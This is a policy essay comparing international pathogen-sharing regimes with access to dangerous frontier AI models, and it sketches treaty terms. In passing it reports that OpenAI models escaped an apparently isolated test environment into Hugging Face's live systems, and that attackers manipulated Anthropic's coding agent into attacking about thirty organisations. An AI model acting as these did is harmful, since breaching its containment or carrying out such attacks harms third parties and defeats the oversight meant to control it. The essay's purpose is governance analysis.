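Even a narrow rule would need support abroad, since a laboratory in one country can publish what another restricts. The rule's designers want every country with major biological laboratories to adopt similar rules. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, argues that the United States and China share an interest in common standards because neither could confine an engineered epidemic to the other. But a country that supplies viruses would want to know who decides which scientists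 may see the data. If an American board classified the data, the supplying country's scientists could need American permission to see it, as Indonesia's might have in 2012.

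## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Pathogens and AI models differ in who holds them, how easily they spread and how long other countries can manage without them.

| | Influenza samples | Genetic sequences | Smallpox virus | Weights of the strongest AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The country with the outbreak | Anyone, once a laboratory publishes them | Two authorised laboratories, in the United States and Russia | A few companies in the United States and China |
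| Where it comes from | Nature | Nature, read by a laboratory | Nature, though the disease is gone | Very large investment |
| Cost of copying | Moderate: a laboratory has to grow the virus | Almost nothing | Moderate with a sample, high from synthetic DNA | Almost nothing for the file, a lot to run it |
| Substitutes | Neighbours' strains, and sequences for some tasks | Another country's sequence of the same virus | A milder relative, for making vaccine | Rival closed models, then open-weight ones months later |
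| How fast its value fades | Months to years, as the virus changes | Fast for surveillance, slowly for research | Hardly at all | Months, as better models appear |
| Can outsiders check who has it? | Only inside the WHO's tracking system | No | Only at the two laboratories | Not for copies; large training sites are easier to find |
| Harm from one leak | Often limited, if the virus is already circulating | Irreversible, and serious for extinct or enhanced viruses | Possibly an epidemic | Irreversible, with many possible attackers |
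| Who bears the harm | Everyone, with poorer countries last in line for vaccine | Everyone | Everyone, with little vaccine in poorer countries | Organisations slow to repair software; everyone, if the misuse is biological |

### How copying and time affect control

Model weights are most like genetic sequences, since both are files that nobody can recall after publication. A developer that keeps its weights private controls them more like a laboratory controls its smallpox samples, but a copy of the weights is easier to steal and hide than a sample. Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, would fit on a single hard drive. Inspectors cannot prove that no smallpox sample ever left the CDC laboratory in Atlanta, and it would be even harder to prove that a developer's weights exist in only one place.

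An international body could find out who was training a powerful model more easily than who already had a copy of one, because training takes a large data centre and a great deal of electricity. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares training to enriching uranium, which also depends on a scarce input that governments can regulate.

Influenza samples and AI models both lose value with time. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. ORF Middle East, a research organisation, considers Chinese open-weight models already good enough for most business work. A country that cannot get the strongest model does not have to wait long for one that is adequate for ordinary purposes.

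A late substitute is less useful for defence against hackers, because attackers can download it on the same day as defenders. Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an open model that stayed four months behind would put every defensive operation "on a clock". He also thinks a short lead could come to matter more. A few months make little difference when a new product takes two years to reach the market, but if AI speeds up research and manufacturing, a country that always gets the best model first could build on its lead each time.

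A leaked virus can spread on its own from one infected person, whereas leaked model weights do nothing until somebody runs them. Many people can then use the weights at once against different targets, and the victims may have no connection with the developer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment, had reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes this case and that of Costa Rica, which declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals attacked its government's computers.

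### Who needs whom

Indonesia had H5N1 samples that richer countries with vaccine factories needed. The strongest AI models belong to a few companies in two countries, and everyone else is asking for access. Countries without such models want protection made abroad, much as Indonesia did, but most of them have nothing to offer that is as hard to replace as those samples.

They cannot easily make their own models either, whereas Indonesia got its bargaining power from an outbreak it had not sought. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running leading models, and that the cost of training one multiplies by two to three and a half each year. Leicht estimated that a group of allied countries would need about $500 billion over four years to build a competitive model, and he doubted that any treasury would happily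 pay its share.

Developers also have a better claim to ownership than Indonesia had, because they paid to train their models, whereas H5N1 was not a product of Indonesian investment, as Fidler noted in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*. Other countries therefore need a different argument for a share of the benefits. One is that AI exposes them to risks they did not choose. Another is that their people wrote some of the text used to train the models. Belfield suggests that this data may be analogous to the genetic resources that poorer countries supply under biodiversity law, but leaves open how much bargaining power it gives them. It probably gives them little, because developers have already copied much of it.

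Access to a hosted AI model is also easier to take away than a vaccine. A manufacturer cannot withdraw a dose once a country has received it, but a host can end a country's access to a model. *Import Imperatives*, by Leicht, points out that nobody can stockpile AI capability. An exporter can raise its prices, reduce the supply when computing power is short, or cut a country off. Writing in February 2026, Leicht expected complete cut-offs to be rare because they would ruin the exporter's credibility. Four months later, the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

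### What countries without leading models could withhold

These countries still have some influence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an "AI middle-power" as a country or bloc that hosts no leading developer but can use its market, regional influence or regulation to affect how developers release and sell their models.

The EU is the clearest example of market access as leverage over AI developers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the EU AI Office has a published legal basis for demanding information about general-purpose models and testing them. Developers want to sell in Europe, so threatening to restrict sales gives the EU some influence over them. But carrying out the threat would deprive European banks and hospitals of a model they wanted. A small country that made the same threat would mainly harm itself.

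**Chip-making equipment.** The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In theory, refusing to supply them could slow every leading AI developer. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, gives reasons to doubt the threat. ASML earned less than 1% of its 2025 revenue in Europe, so it depends on customers in Asia and the United States. It builds the machines' light source in San Diego, and American law can restrict foreign products that rely on American technology. The Dutch government has limited ASML's exports before, but under American pressure.

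Belfield thinks American allies could gain more influence by combining the Dutch machines with chip factories in Taiwan and suppliers in Japan and South Korea. He acknowledges that the Asian allies would be reluctant to do this because they depend on the United States for defence against China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises countries not to use these supplies to apply pressure, because Washington could respond with conditions on chips and cloud services.

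A threat can also lose its force once a country has carried it out. According to the Bennett School (2026), South Korea developed its own industry after Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to it in 2019. ASML's machines would be much harder to replace, but a cut-off would give other countries a strong reason to try.

Developers are short of computing power, so a country that can quickly provide land and electricity has bargaining power. Leicht proposes that countries offer a large data centre within one to two years and ask in return for the same commercial models that American customers get. The developer would then have its own reason to lobby Washington against restrictions. Foreign sites may become more attractive if Americans resist new data centres at home. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey in which opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points in four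 months.

This offer is more credible than a threat over chips, because a country can decline to build. But Leicht knew of no existing deal with such a guarantee, and equal treatment would not have kept foreign users' access to Fable 5 in June, since American customers lost it too.

**Data.** In March 2026 Ukraine announced that allies could train AI models on millions of its drone videos but could not take the videos away. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that this gives Ukraine some influence because the war keeps producing new footage, which a partner would lose by leaving. It adds that Ukraine depends too heavily on its allies to make a credible threat to withhold everything. Few countries have data this distinctive, though German and Japanese factories may have data that robot developers would want.

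**Incident reports.** A government could threaten not to tell a foreign developer about attacks carried out with the developer's model. This is the least credible threat, because the government would probably need the developer's help to stop the attacks. A bank or ministry might still report an attack late to protect its reputation, much as a health minister might delay announcing a new virus.

Countries could strengthen their position by negotiating together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) suggests that a bloc could appeal to the interest it shares with developers in keeping customers' trust and preventing systemic disruption. But the United States can offer individual members separate deals, as it did with African countries during the pandemic talks. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter from 2026 that warned members of an American supply-chain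 initiative against joining "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with that one. Reuters, which reported the draft, could not establish whether the department would send it.

### What corresponds to a virus sample

An influenza sample gives early warning, so it is less useful if it arrives late. The closest equivalent in AI could be a model's weights, the results of safety tests, or reports of attacks and flaws.

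Experts can learn most about a model by examining its weights directly, but a hospital can use hosted access to Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own software without having a copy. Anyone who has a copy can keep using it for years, and each additional copy is another that could be stolen. In the influenza exchange, Mythos 5 is more like the vaccine than the virus samples, because companies make it at great expense and other people need it for protection. For security purposes, its weights are more like the smallpox stocks.

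Safety test results fit the comparison with pathogen sharing better. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published a joint assessment of the model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

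That gave defenders everywhere a few days' warning of what anyone would soon be able to download. When a WHO laboratory finds that a new influenza strain resists a drug, the finding is similarly useful, even to doctors who will never handle the virus. A test result also goes out of date when the developer releases a new version, so testers, like flu laboratories, have to keep testing.

Some results are dangerous to publish in full. Exact instructions for getting around a model's safeguards would help attackers, as officials feared the H5N1 papers would. Testers of a hosted model can publish their general conclusion and send the instructions only to the developer so it can fix the safeguards, but that is not enough for an open-weight model.

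Reports of attacks are the closest match to pathogen sharing. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked its coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could see what the attackers asked the agent to do, while the victims had evidence of what happened inside their networks. Anthropic published its account in November. It may have needed the time to investigate, but an earlier warning could have helped other possible targets.

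Developers need evidence of attacks, and countries without leading models can supply it because an attack can happen anywhere. According to Chatham House, a malicious program reached more than 200,000 computers worldwide in 2017 and disrupted English hospitals before a researcher found a way to switch it off. The first evidence of a new attack method could come from a hospital or water company in a country with no AI industry. But a successful method usually turns up elsewhere too, so a country that withheld its evidence might soon lose its bargaining power, as Brazil did when Zika reached Puerto Rico.

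Software flaws need more careful handling than virus samples. A laboratory can send a sample to several trusted laboratories without making more people ill, but telling many people about an unfixed flaw risks telling an attacker. Speed matters most when the person who finds the flaw reports it to whoever maintains the software. Other users mainly need to know when a fix is ready.

Fidler distinguished sharing viruses for surveillance from sharing them to make vaccines. Governments could make a similar distinction in AI by exchanging test results and attack reports, so that people could get warnings before the dispute over who may use the strongest models is settled.

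### A bargaining example

Suppose one country has a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and a coalition of other countries wants hosted access to it. The coalition offers data-centre sites and attack reports in return. The following figures are invented.

Without access to the model, the coalition suffers an extra $100 million a month in damage from attacks until it finds an equally good one. The country with the model loses $50 million a month without the sites and reports, which it would need two years to replace, so it would lose $1.2 billion without a deal. A deal would prevent both sides' losses. They agree to split the total gain equally, so the side with more to lose pays the other side half the difference between their losses.

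| Time until the coalition has a substitute | Coalition's loss without a deal | Model country's loss without a deal | Payment | Each side's gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $300 million | $1.2 billion | Model country pays $450 million | $750 million |
| 12 months | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | None | $1.2 billion |
| 24 months | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion | Coalition pays $600 million | $1.8 billion |

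If a substitute is three months away, the coalition can hold out, and the country with the model has to offer better terms, perhaps free use or a lower price. If the substitute is two years away, waiting would hurt the coalition more, so it ends up paying.

The result also depends on how quickly the country with the model could replace what the coalition contributes. If it could replace the sites and reports in three months, it would lose only $150 million without a deal. The coalition would then have to pay $75 million even if its own substitute were three months away, and $1.125 billion if that substitute were two years away.

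These figures might overstate how much an open-weight substitute would help the coalition. Suppose attackers download it the day it appears and cause another $400 million of damage, which the coalition could have prevented with earlier access. The coalition's loss with a three-month substitute rises to $700 million, and the payment it receives falls to $250 million. If the extra damage exceeded $900 million, the coalition would have to pay instead.

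Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability. With the original figures, that lag would put the coalition in the stronger position, but only because its contribution would take two years to replace. Indonesia's H5N1 samples were that hard to replace, but most countries' sites, data or reports probably are not. An equal split also assumes that both sides can bear their losses equally well. A poor country whose hospitals had stopped working would probably concede sooner than a rich one that had lost some income.

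### Whether the comparison misleads

A serious argument against using pathogen agreements as a model for AI at all is that companies build AI models on purpose and governments want more capable ones for themselves, whereas nobody chose to create H5N1 and every government wanted to get rid of it. The most important decision may therefore be whether a company should train or release a model, which comes before any question of sharing it. A government that expects a trade like samples for vaccines might also overestimate what it has to offer and spend years negotiating an exchange that developers don't need.

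Other precedents may fit the strongest models better. Woodward and Rogoyski discuss GPS, which the United States could deny to other countries in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe and China build their own satellite navigation systems and Russia revive an old one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. In the 1990s the United States also restricted exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software. These examples suggest that countries denied access to AI will build alternatives, and that software will spread despite controls.

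This argument is largely right about model weights. Countries without leading models have no natural supply of anything developers must have, so they cannot simply repeat Indonesia's bargain. But *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, suggests that leading countries may share AI even without pressure, to win partners, encourage others to adopt safety standards, or strengthen everyone's defences. The paper also warns that recipients could become dependent. A leading country can also more easily withdraw a benefit it gives for its own reasons than one it owes in exchange for something it needs.

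The older technologies are less helpful as precedents for sharing warnings. A GPS receiver, for example, works without its owner reporting anything. Defending against AI-assisted attacks requires a steady supply of evidence from victims, developers and testers in many countries, and much of it is useful only briefly. The WHO influenza network gathers evidence of this kind, including from countries that make no vaccine.

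Such cooperation can still fail, as it did when Indonesia concluded that others were using its viruses and keeping the benefits. A country that promptly reported attacks but could not use the models needed to repair its systems would have much the same complaint.

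## What an agreement on dangerous models could contain

An agreement on dangerous AI models would have to settle which models it covers, who keeps the weights, who may use the models and on what terms, and what happens when someone breaks the rules. Governments have tried to answer similar questions for pathogens. Some of their answers would work better for hosted models than they did for viruses, because a host can monitor users and cut off their access. Others would work worse, because AI developers need little from most of the countries that want access.

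### Which models it covers

Governments could decide which models an agreement covers by listing them by name, setting a test, or doing both. The 2012 American research rules relied on a list of pathogens, so they did not cover dangerous work on others. A list of models would go out of date much faster, since developers release new versions every few months.

Most treaty proposals instead base their thresholds on the amount of computation used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and finds thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Governments can check this number before a model exists, because large training runs need chips that few companies make. But it is a rough guide to danger, and fixed thresholds go out of date. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms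 halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth of that in two years, and would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶.

A test of what the model can do addresses the actual concern more directly, but testers can miss capabilities. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in a prompt's wording can change the results a lot, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not treat its tests as proof that a model is safe. If a low score on a hacking test exempted a model from the rules, developers would have a reason to run weak tests.

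Using all three is probably best. Models above a low computation threshold would have to be tested, the test results would determine which ones to restrict, and a public register would list the restricted models. Negotiators on the PABS annex were moving towards a similar mix of a list and criteria. Specialised biological tools would need their own criteria, because their danger can come from their training data rather than their size.

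The register should have expiry dates, unlike a list of pathogens. Smallpox is as dangerous now as it was in 1980, but restricting a hosted model mostly inconveniences defenders once anyone can download another that is equally good at hacking.

A model should also be tested before its developer's own staff use it widely. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were running in an internal test, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that rules about public release do little to prevent this kind of accident.

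### Who keeps the weights

Dozens of laboratories gave up their smallpox virus so that only two would have to guard it. The same reasoning applies to model weights, since every extra copy is another that could be stolen. But most countries had no use for smallpox, whereas developers make their money from their models and will not hand them over. The weights should therefore stay with the developer, and outside inspectors should check how well it protects them.

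The WHO inspects the smallpox laboratories every two years. An AI model can be out of date within that time, so inspectors would have to visit before its release. They would probably find security problems. In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no developer met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal groups and disloyal employees.

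An international body could also hold a copy of the model, so that no single government could cut everyone else off. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mentions a possible template, the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is a reserve for countries that lose their normal supply. Unlike the bank's fuel, which cannot be used directly in a weapon, a copy of a hacking model's weights could be used directly in an attack.

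A safer reserve would consist of open-weight models that are already public. Members would need their own computers to run them, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that these would cost a country tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so small countries would do better to share computers. The models in this reserve would be months behind the best closed ones, but nobody could cut off members' access to them.

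### Who may use a hosted model, and on what contract

The PIP Framework's standard contract for companies is a good starting point, and a host could enforce it more easily than the WHO can.

The PIP contracts don't bind governments, however, and the American order of June 2026 showed the same gap in AI. To close it, governments whose companies develop the models would have to make promises to one another. Woodward and Rogoyski want them to publish their criteria for restricting a model, consult other countries in advance, make exceptions for allies and provide remedies. During the shutdown, a White House official said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" (The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*), which gave the allies no right to be consulted.

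Woodward and Rogoyski would let national cybersecurity agencies, operators of essential services and people who respond to cyberattacks keep access to dangerous models even when other users lose it. The agreement should do the same for maintainers of widely used software, because their fixes also protect countries that never join.

Member governments could nominate these organisations, and the developer could vet them. A refusal should come with reasons and a right of appeal, which buyers turned down by Australia Group members do not have.

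The contract should be the same for everyone, unlike the PIP contracts, which left important terms to negotiation. It would also need a clause extending access to the next version of a model, since ENISA's access to Mythos 5 did not carry over.

### What developers and users owe

Influenza vaccine makers accept obligations in return for new viruses, but AI developers would need another reason to accept them. Members could require developers to sign a contract before selling AI services in their countries, an idea the campaign group KEI proposed for pandemic products. Ho and colleagues give an example from aviation, where countries refuse flights from places that do not meet international safety standards. The contract requirement could work if the EU or another large market took part, but a group of small countries would risk losing the services.

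In a study for the research centre GovAI, Clare and colleagues sort the possible benefits into development resources (such as computing power), access to finished models, and money. They consider defensive uses of AI less risky to share than some other benefits. The most suitable benefit for a model with strong hacking abilities is therefore reserved computing time, which poorer members could use to check their own systems.

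This set-aside would be easier to monitor than one for vaccines. No pandemic has tested the PIP promises in 15 years, whereas a developer would have to deliver computing time every month, so members would quickly notice a missed delivery.

A levy could fund the agreement. *Position* (2026) proposes "token taxes", which would tax AI by how many tokens, or small pieces of text, a model reads and writes. Taxing use would give revenue to countries that have few chips or developers to tax. Governments would have to make the tax compulsory, because few companies have paid into the voluntary Cali Fund. Each country could tax use within its borders without waiting for a treaty, though developers might pass the cost on to local customers.

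*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that development banks help pay for computing power in poorer countries. It also recommends shared public facilities that give priority to public-interest projects, under published criteria and independent review.

Users would also have to report flaws to whoever maintains the software and send evidence of attacks to a common pool. Woodward and Rogoyski propose protecting developers from legal liability when they disclose an attack, since a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to keep quiet. Countries that contribute reports should be able to use the models to fix the problems those reports reveal.

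### What changes in an emergency

During an influenza pandemic, the WHO's director-general can relax the rules on recording shipments so that virus samples move faster. In an AI emergency, it may be unclear whether to widen or narrow access. If criminals are attacking hospitals around the world, more defenders need the best model immediately, but that model may have to go offline if someone has found a way around its safeguards.

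The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mainly by Chinese institutions with foreign experts, suggests joint procedures for halting a model's deployment, suspending risky experiments and freezing financial flows. Besides these restrictions, an agreement would need procedures for giving defenders more computing time and approving new defenders within hours.

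A full conference of members could not act that quickly. A small panel on permanent duty could order a change for, say, two weeks, after which the members would have to confirm it. A suspension should apply only to the users or functions that cause the danger. Under that rule, the United States could have withdrawn Fable 5 from the public in June while approved defenders kept using Mythos 5.

The set-aside should apply even when there is no emergency, unlike the Pandemic Agreement's, because most cyberattacks would fall below any threshold for a global crisis.

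### How breaches come to light

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but an AI agreement could have them, because large training sites are hard to hide. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on developing and deploying dangerous models can be verified and independently audited.

Belfield describes one method in which an auditor sends mathematical problems to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that does not return an answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing. The method would not find a stolen copy of the weights.

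A user who breaks the contract could lose access, as on GISAID, but someone other than the developer should hear appeals. The penalty should apply only to the account at fault, because cutting off a whole country over one official's misuse of the model would leave its hospitals exposed.

For a developer, the main penalty would be losing the right to sell in member countries. There is no equally strong penalty for a powerful government that cuts off foreign users. The World Internet Conference proposes regular reviews so that violations would damage a country's reputation. The risk of that damage might influence a medium-sized exporter, but it probably would not have changed the American decision in June.

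### One model, step by step

Suppose 60 countries, including the United States, have joined such an agreement, and 40 of them are poor enough to qualify for the set-aside. An American developer has trained a new model. The figures below are invented, except for the six months an open-weight model takes to catch up, which matches the lower end of Epoch AI's estimate for hacking ability.

1. The training run passes the computation threshold, so the developer notifies the agreement's secretariat.
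2. Two public testing institutes, one American and one foreign, examine the model with its safeguards off. It breaks into a well-defended practice network in seven of ten attempts. The limit is five, so the model goes on the register.
3. Inspectors check the developer's security. The weights stay on its computers.
4. Member governments nominate defenders. The developer has two weeks to accept each one or give reasons for refusing. Approved defenders sign the standard contract, which lets them examine only systems they run or software they maintain.
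5. The developer sets aside 5% of the computing time it provides to defenders for the 40 poorer members.
6. After six months the restriction ends unless the members renew it.

If the developer provides a million hours of use a month, the set-aside is 50,000 hours, or 1,250 for each of the 40 countries. A thorough check of one hospital's software takes 25 hours, so each country can check 50 hospitals a month and 300 in six months. At $20 an hour, the set-aside costs the developer up to $1 million a month in lost sales.

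Delay would reduce the benefit considerably. If nominations and vetting take two months, each country can check 200 hospitals before an equally capable open-weight model appears. The scheme would work better if governments had their defenders approved before a model was ready.

Repairs would be a bigger bottleneck. If a country's technicians can fix only ten hospitals a month, they will have fixed 40 of the 200 by the time attackers get an equivalent model. The other 160 will have lists of unrepaired flaws, which would be useful to attackers who stole them. The country would do better to check ten hospitals a month and spend the remaining 1,000 hours writing and testing repairs, or exchange those hours for technicians paid by the developer.

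Some defenders would not want to use the model. A ministry that uses it to check its software reveals the software's weaknesses to an American company, and American authorities may be able to make the company hand over that data. The developer could promise to delete the results, but the agreement relies on the developer's logs to detect misuse. An independent auditor could keep the logs instead, if the governments could find one they all trusted.

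A member's cybersecurity agency might also keep the flaws it finds secret so that it can use them for spying. The agency and its rivals may run the same software. An auditor could compare the logs with the flaws reported to maintainers, but the agency could claim that it had not yet confirmed an unreported flaw.

The scheme has no good way to handle an order from the developer's own government, since an American company would obey the US government whatever its contract required. A developer outside the agreement could also publish the weights of an equally capable model in the second month, in which case the members should lift the restriction early and use the rest of the set-aside for urgent repairs.

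### How published proposals compare

Few published proposals cover access to a single dangerous model in this much detail. Most are for broader institutions, and they differ in what they offer countries that cannot build leading models.

| Proposal | What it offers countries without leading models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit sharing (Clare and colleagues) | Computing power, cheaper access or a share of the profits | Developers and their governments may not want to give these up |
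| A body that buys or builds AI for underserved countries (Ho and colleagues) | Models suited to local needs, with training and infrastructure | Powerful general models are hard to spread safely |
| A framework convention (Scholefield and colleagues) | A seat in the negotiations from the start | Benefits may depend on later protocols |
| A nuclear-style agency with a chip agreement (Belfield) | Advanced chips and help with using AI, in return for inspections | Chip suppliers gain more power over buyers |
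| A cap on training (Scholefield and colleagues) | Protection from models that nobody may build | It needs the United States and China, and delays AI's benefits for everyone |
| A UN-centred system (World Internet Conference) | Technology transfer, development funds and lighter duties for poorer countries | Weak means of enforcement |

Ho and colleagues propose four institutions. A scientific commission would assess the risks and opportunities, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. A second body would set safety standards, and a third would bring researchers together to work on safety. The fourth, the "Frontier AI Collaborative", would be the most useful to poorer countries. It would resemble Gavi, which funds vaccination in low-income countries and negotiates bulk purchases from manufacturers. But Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would help much in places that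 lack infrastructure and trained people, a problem the hospitals in the example above also had.

A framework convention is a broad treaty that leaves the details to later protocols. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for one by the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who suggest naming the planned protocols and their deadlines at the outset and attracting members with market access and shared benefits. The Convention on Biological Diversity also deferred details, and its protocol on access followed 18 years later. Countries without leading models should therefore insist that the first text include the access terms. Once they have accepted the safety rules, they will have less to offer in return for benefits.

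Belfield proposes an international AI agency that, like the IAEA, would both spread a technology and prevent its misuse. It would set standards, inspect data centres and promote access, and only countries that followed its rules could import the most advanced chips. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention also promises exchange for peaceful purposes, but exporters decide for themselves what to sell. Belfield's proposal would give importing countries a clearer test, but it would work only if supplying countries kept their promise to sell to every country that passed.

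Some proposals would stop the most dangerous models from being built. The strictest cap in the review by Scholefield and colleagues is 10²¹ operations, half of what Belfield estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Other proposals would allow larger models only in a joint international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues prefer audits above a threshold, with a network of public safety institutes that could pause a project if the risk was too high.

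*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to impose such limits if they lose track of AI hardware, if cheaper training makes computation thresholds useless, or if someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model first.

Any cap also needs a way to end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified when the treaty itself would end completely. He recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation works out when development can safely resume. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave earlier with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data centre. Notice would be valuable in an access agreement too. Anthropic's customers received none in June, and four months would have given them time to finish urgent checks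 and move to another model.

A cap would protect every country, including those that could never use the best models. If a model could help cause a pandemic, a cap would serve those countries better than a share of computing time. The choice is harder for models that can hack, because defenders need the same abilities as attackers.

### Objections

Benefit sharing could spread the danger it is meant to reduce. Hosted access keeps the weights in one place, but each new user adds an account that attackers could steal. If each organisation independently has a 0.1% chance of losing control of its account in a given month, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with 50 organisations and 63% with 1,000. This risk is a good reason to expand access in stages and limit each account to the user's own systems, so that a thief gains little. But it does not justify shutting out defenders altogether,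 because attackers are likely to have a similar model within months.

An agreement could also entrench the countries that already lead. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of a partnership with the United States. Even close allies have little say over their access. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington was deciding which NATO members could use the models with the strongest hacking abilities. Published criteria and appeals would make this power less arbitrary but would not remove it. Members should therefore remain free to use open-weight models and buy from rival developers, and the agreement should forbid anyone to make access conditional on giving up that freedom.

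The most serious objection is that the United States and China may not join. The United States decides on access to its models case by case, and China has proposed its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. An agreement without the American government could not guarantee access to American models.

Other countries could still begin with contracts, as the WHO did for influenza vaccines. A group that included the EU could set common terms for developers that sell in their markets, and its members could share test results and attack reports with each other. Developers would have some reason to accept the terms, because a growing share of their income comes from abroad. The United States and China might start with a smaller step. *The Closing Window* suggests that rival powers tell each other where their main AI data centres are and what their unreleased models can do, which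 could be a first step towards inspections.

Bilateral deals are likely to weaken whatever the group agrees. The American specimen agreements have already weakened the pandemic talks, and the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have given 18 close allies better access to chips and models than everyone else. Members will not turn down such offers, so a ban on bilateral deals would fail. A narrower rule might work, under which members could sign separate deals as long as they kept sending attack reports to the common pool, and developers would promise every member terms as good as those of any other foreign customer. A poor country that depended on American aid might still give in if the United States demanded its reports exclusively.

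Negotiations are also much slower than AI development. Indonesia's dispute took more than four years to settle. At the rate Woodward and Rogoyski report, the computation needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 64 in four years. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could deal with urgent risks first, but warn that other countries may then be harder to bring in.

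The treaty should therefore leave out numerical thresholds and model names. It could say who sets the thresholds, how often they must review them and what happens if they miss a deadline, and leave the technical details to the testing institutes. Governments can also approve defenders and agree on a standard contract while the treaty talks continue. If the talks take four years, the models that prompted them will be obsolete, but a hospital that has already been vetted could use the next model as soon as it is ready.
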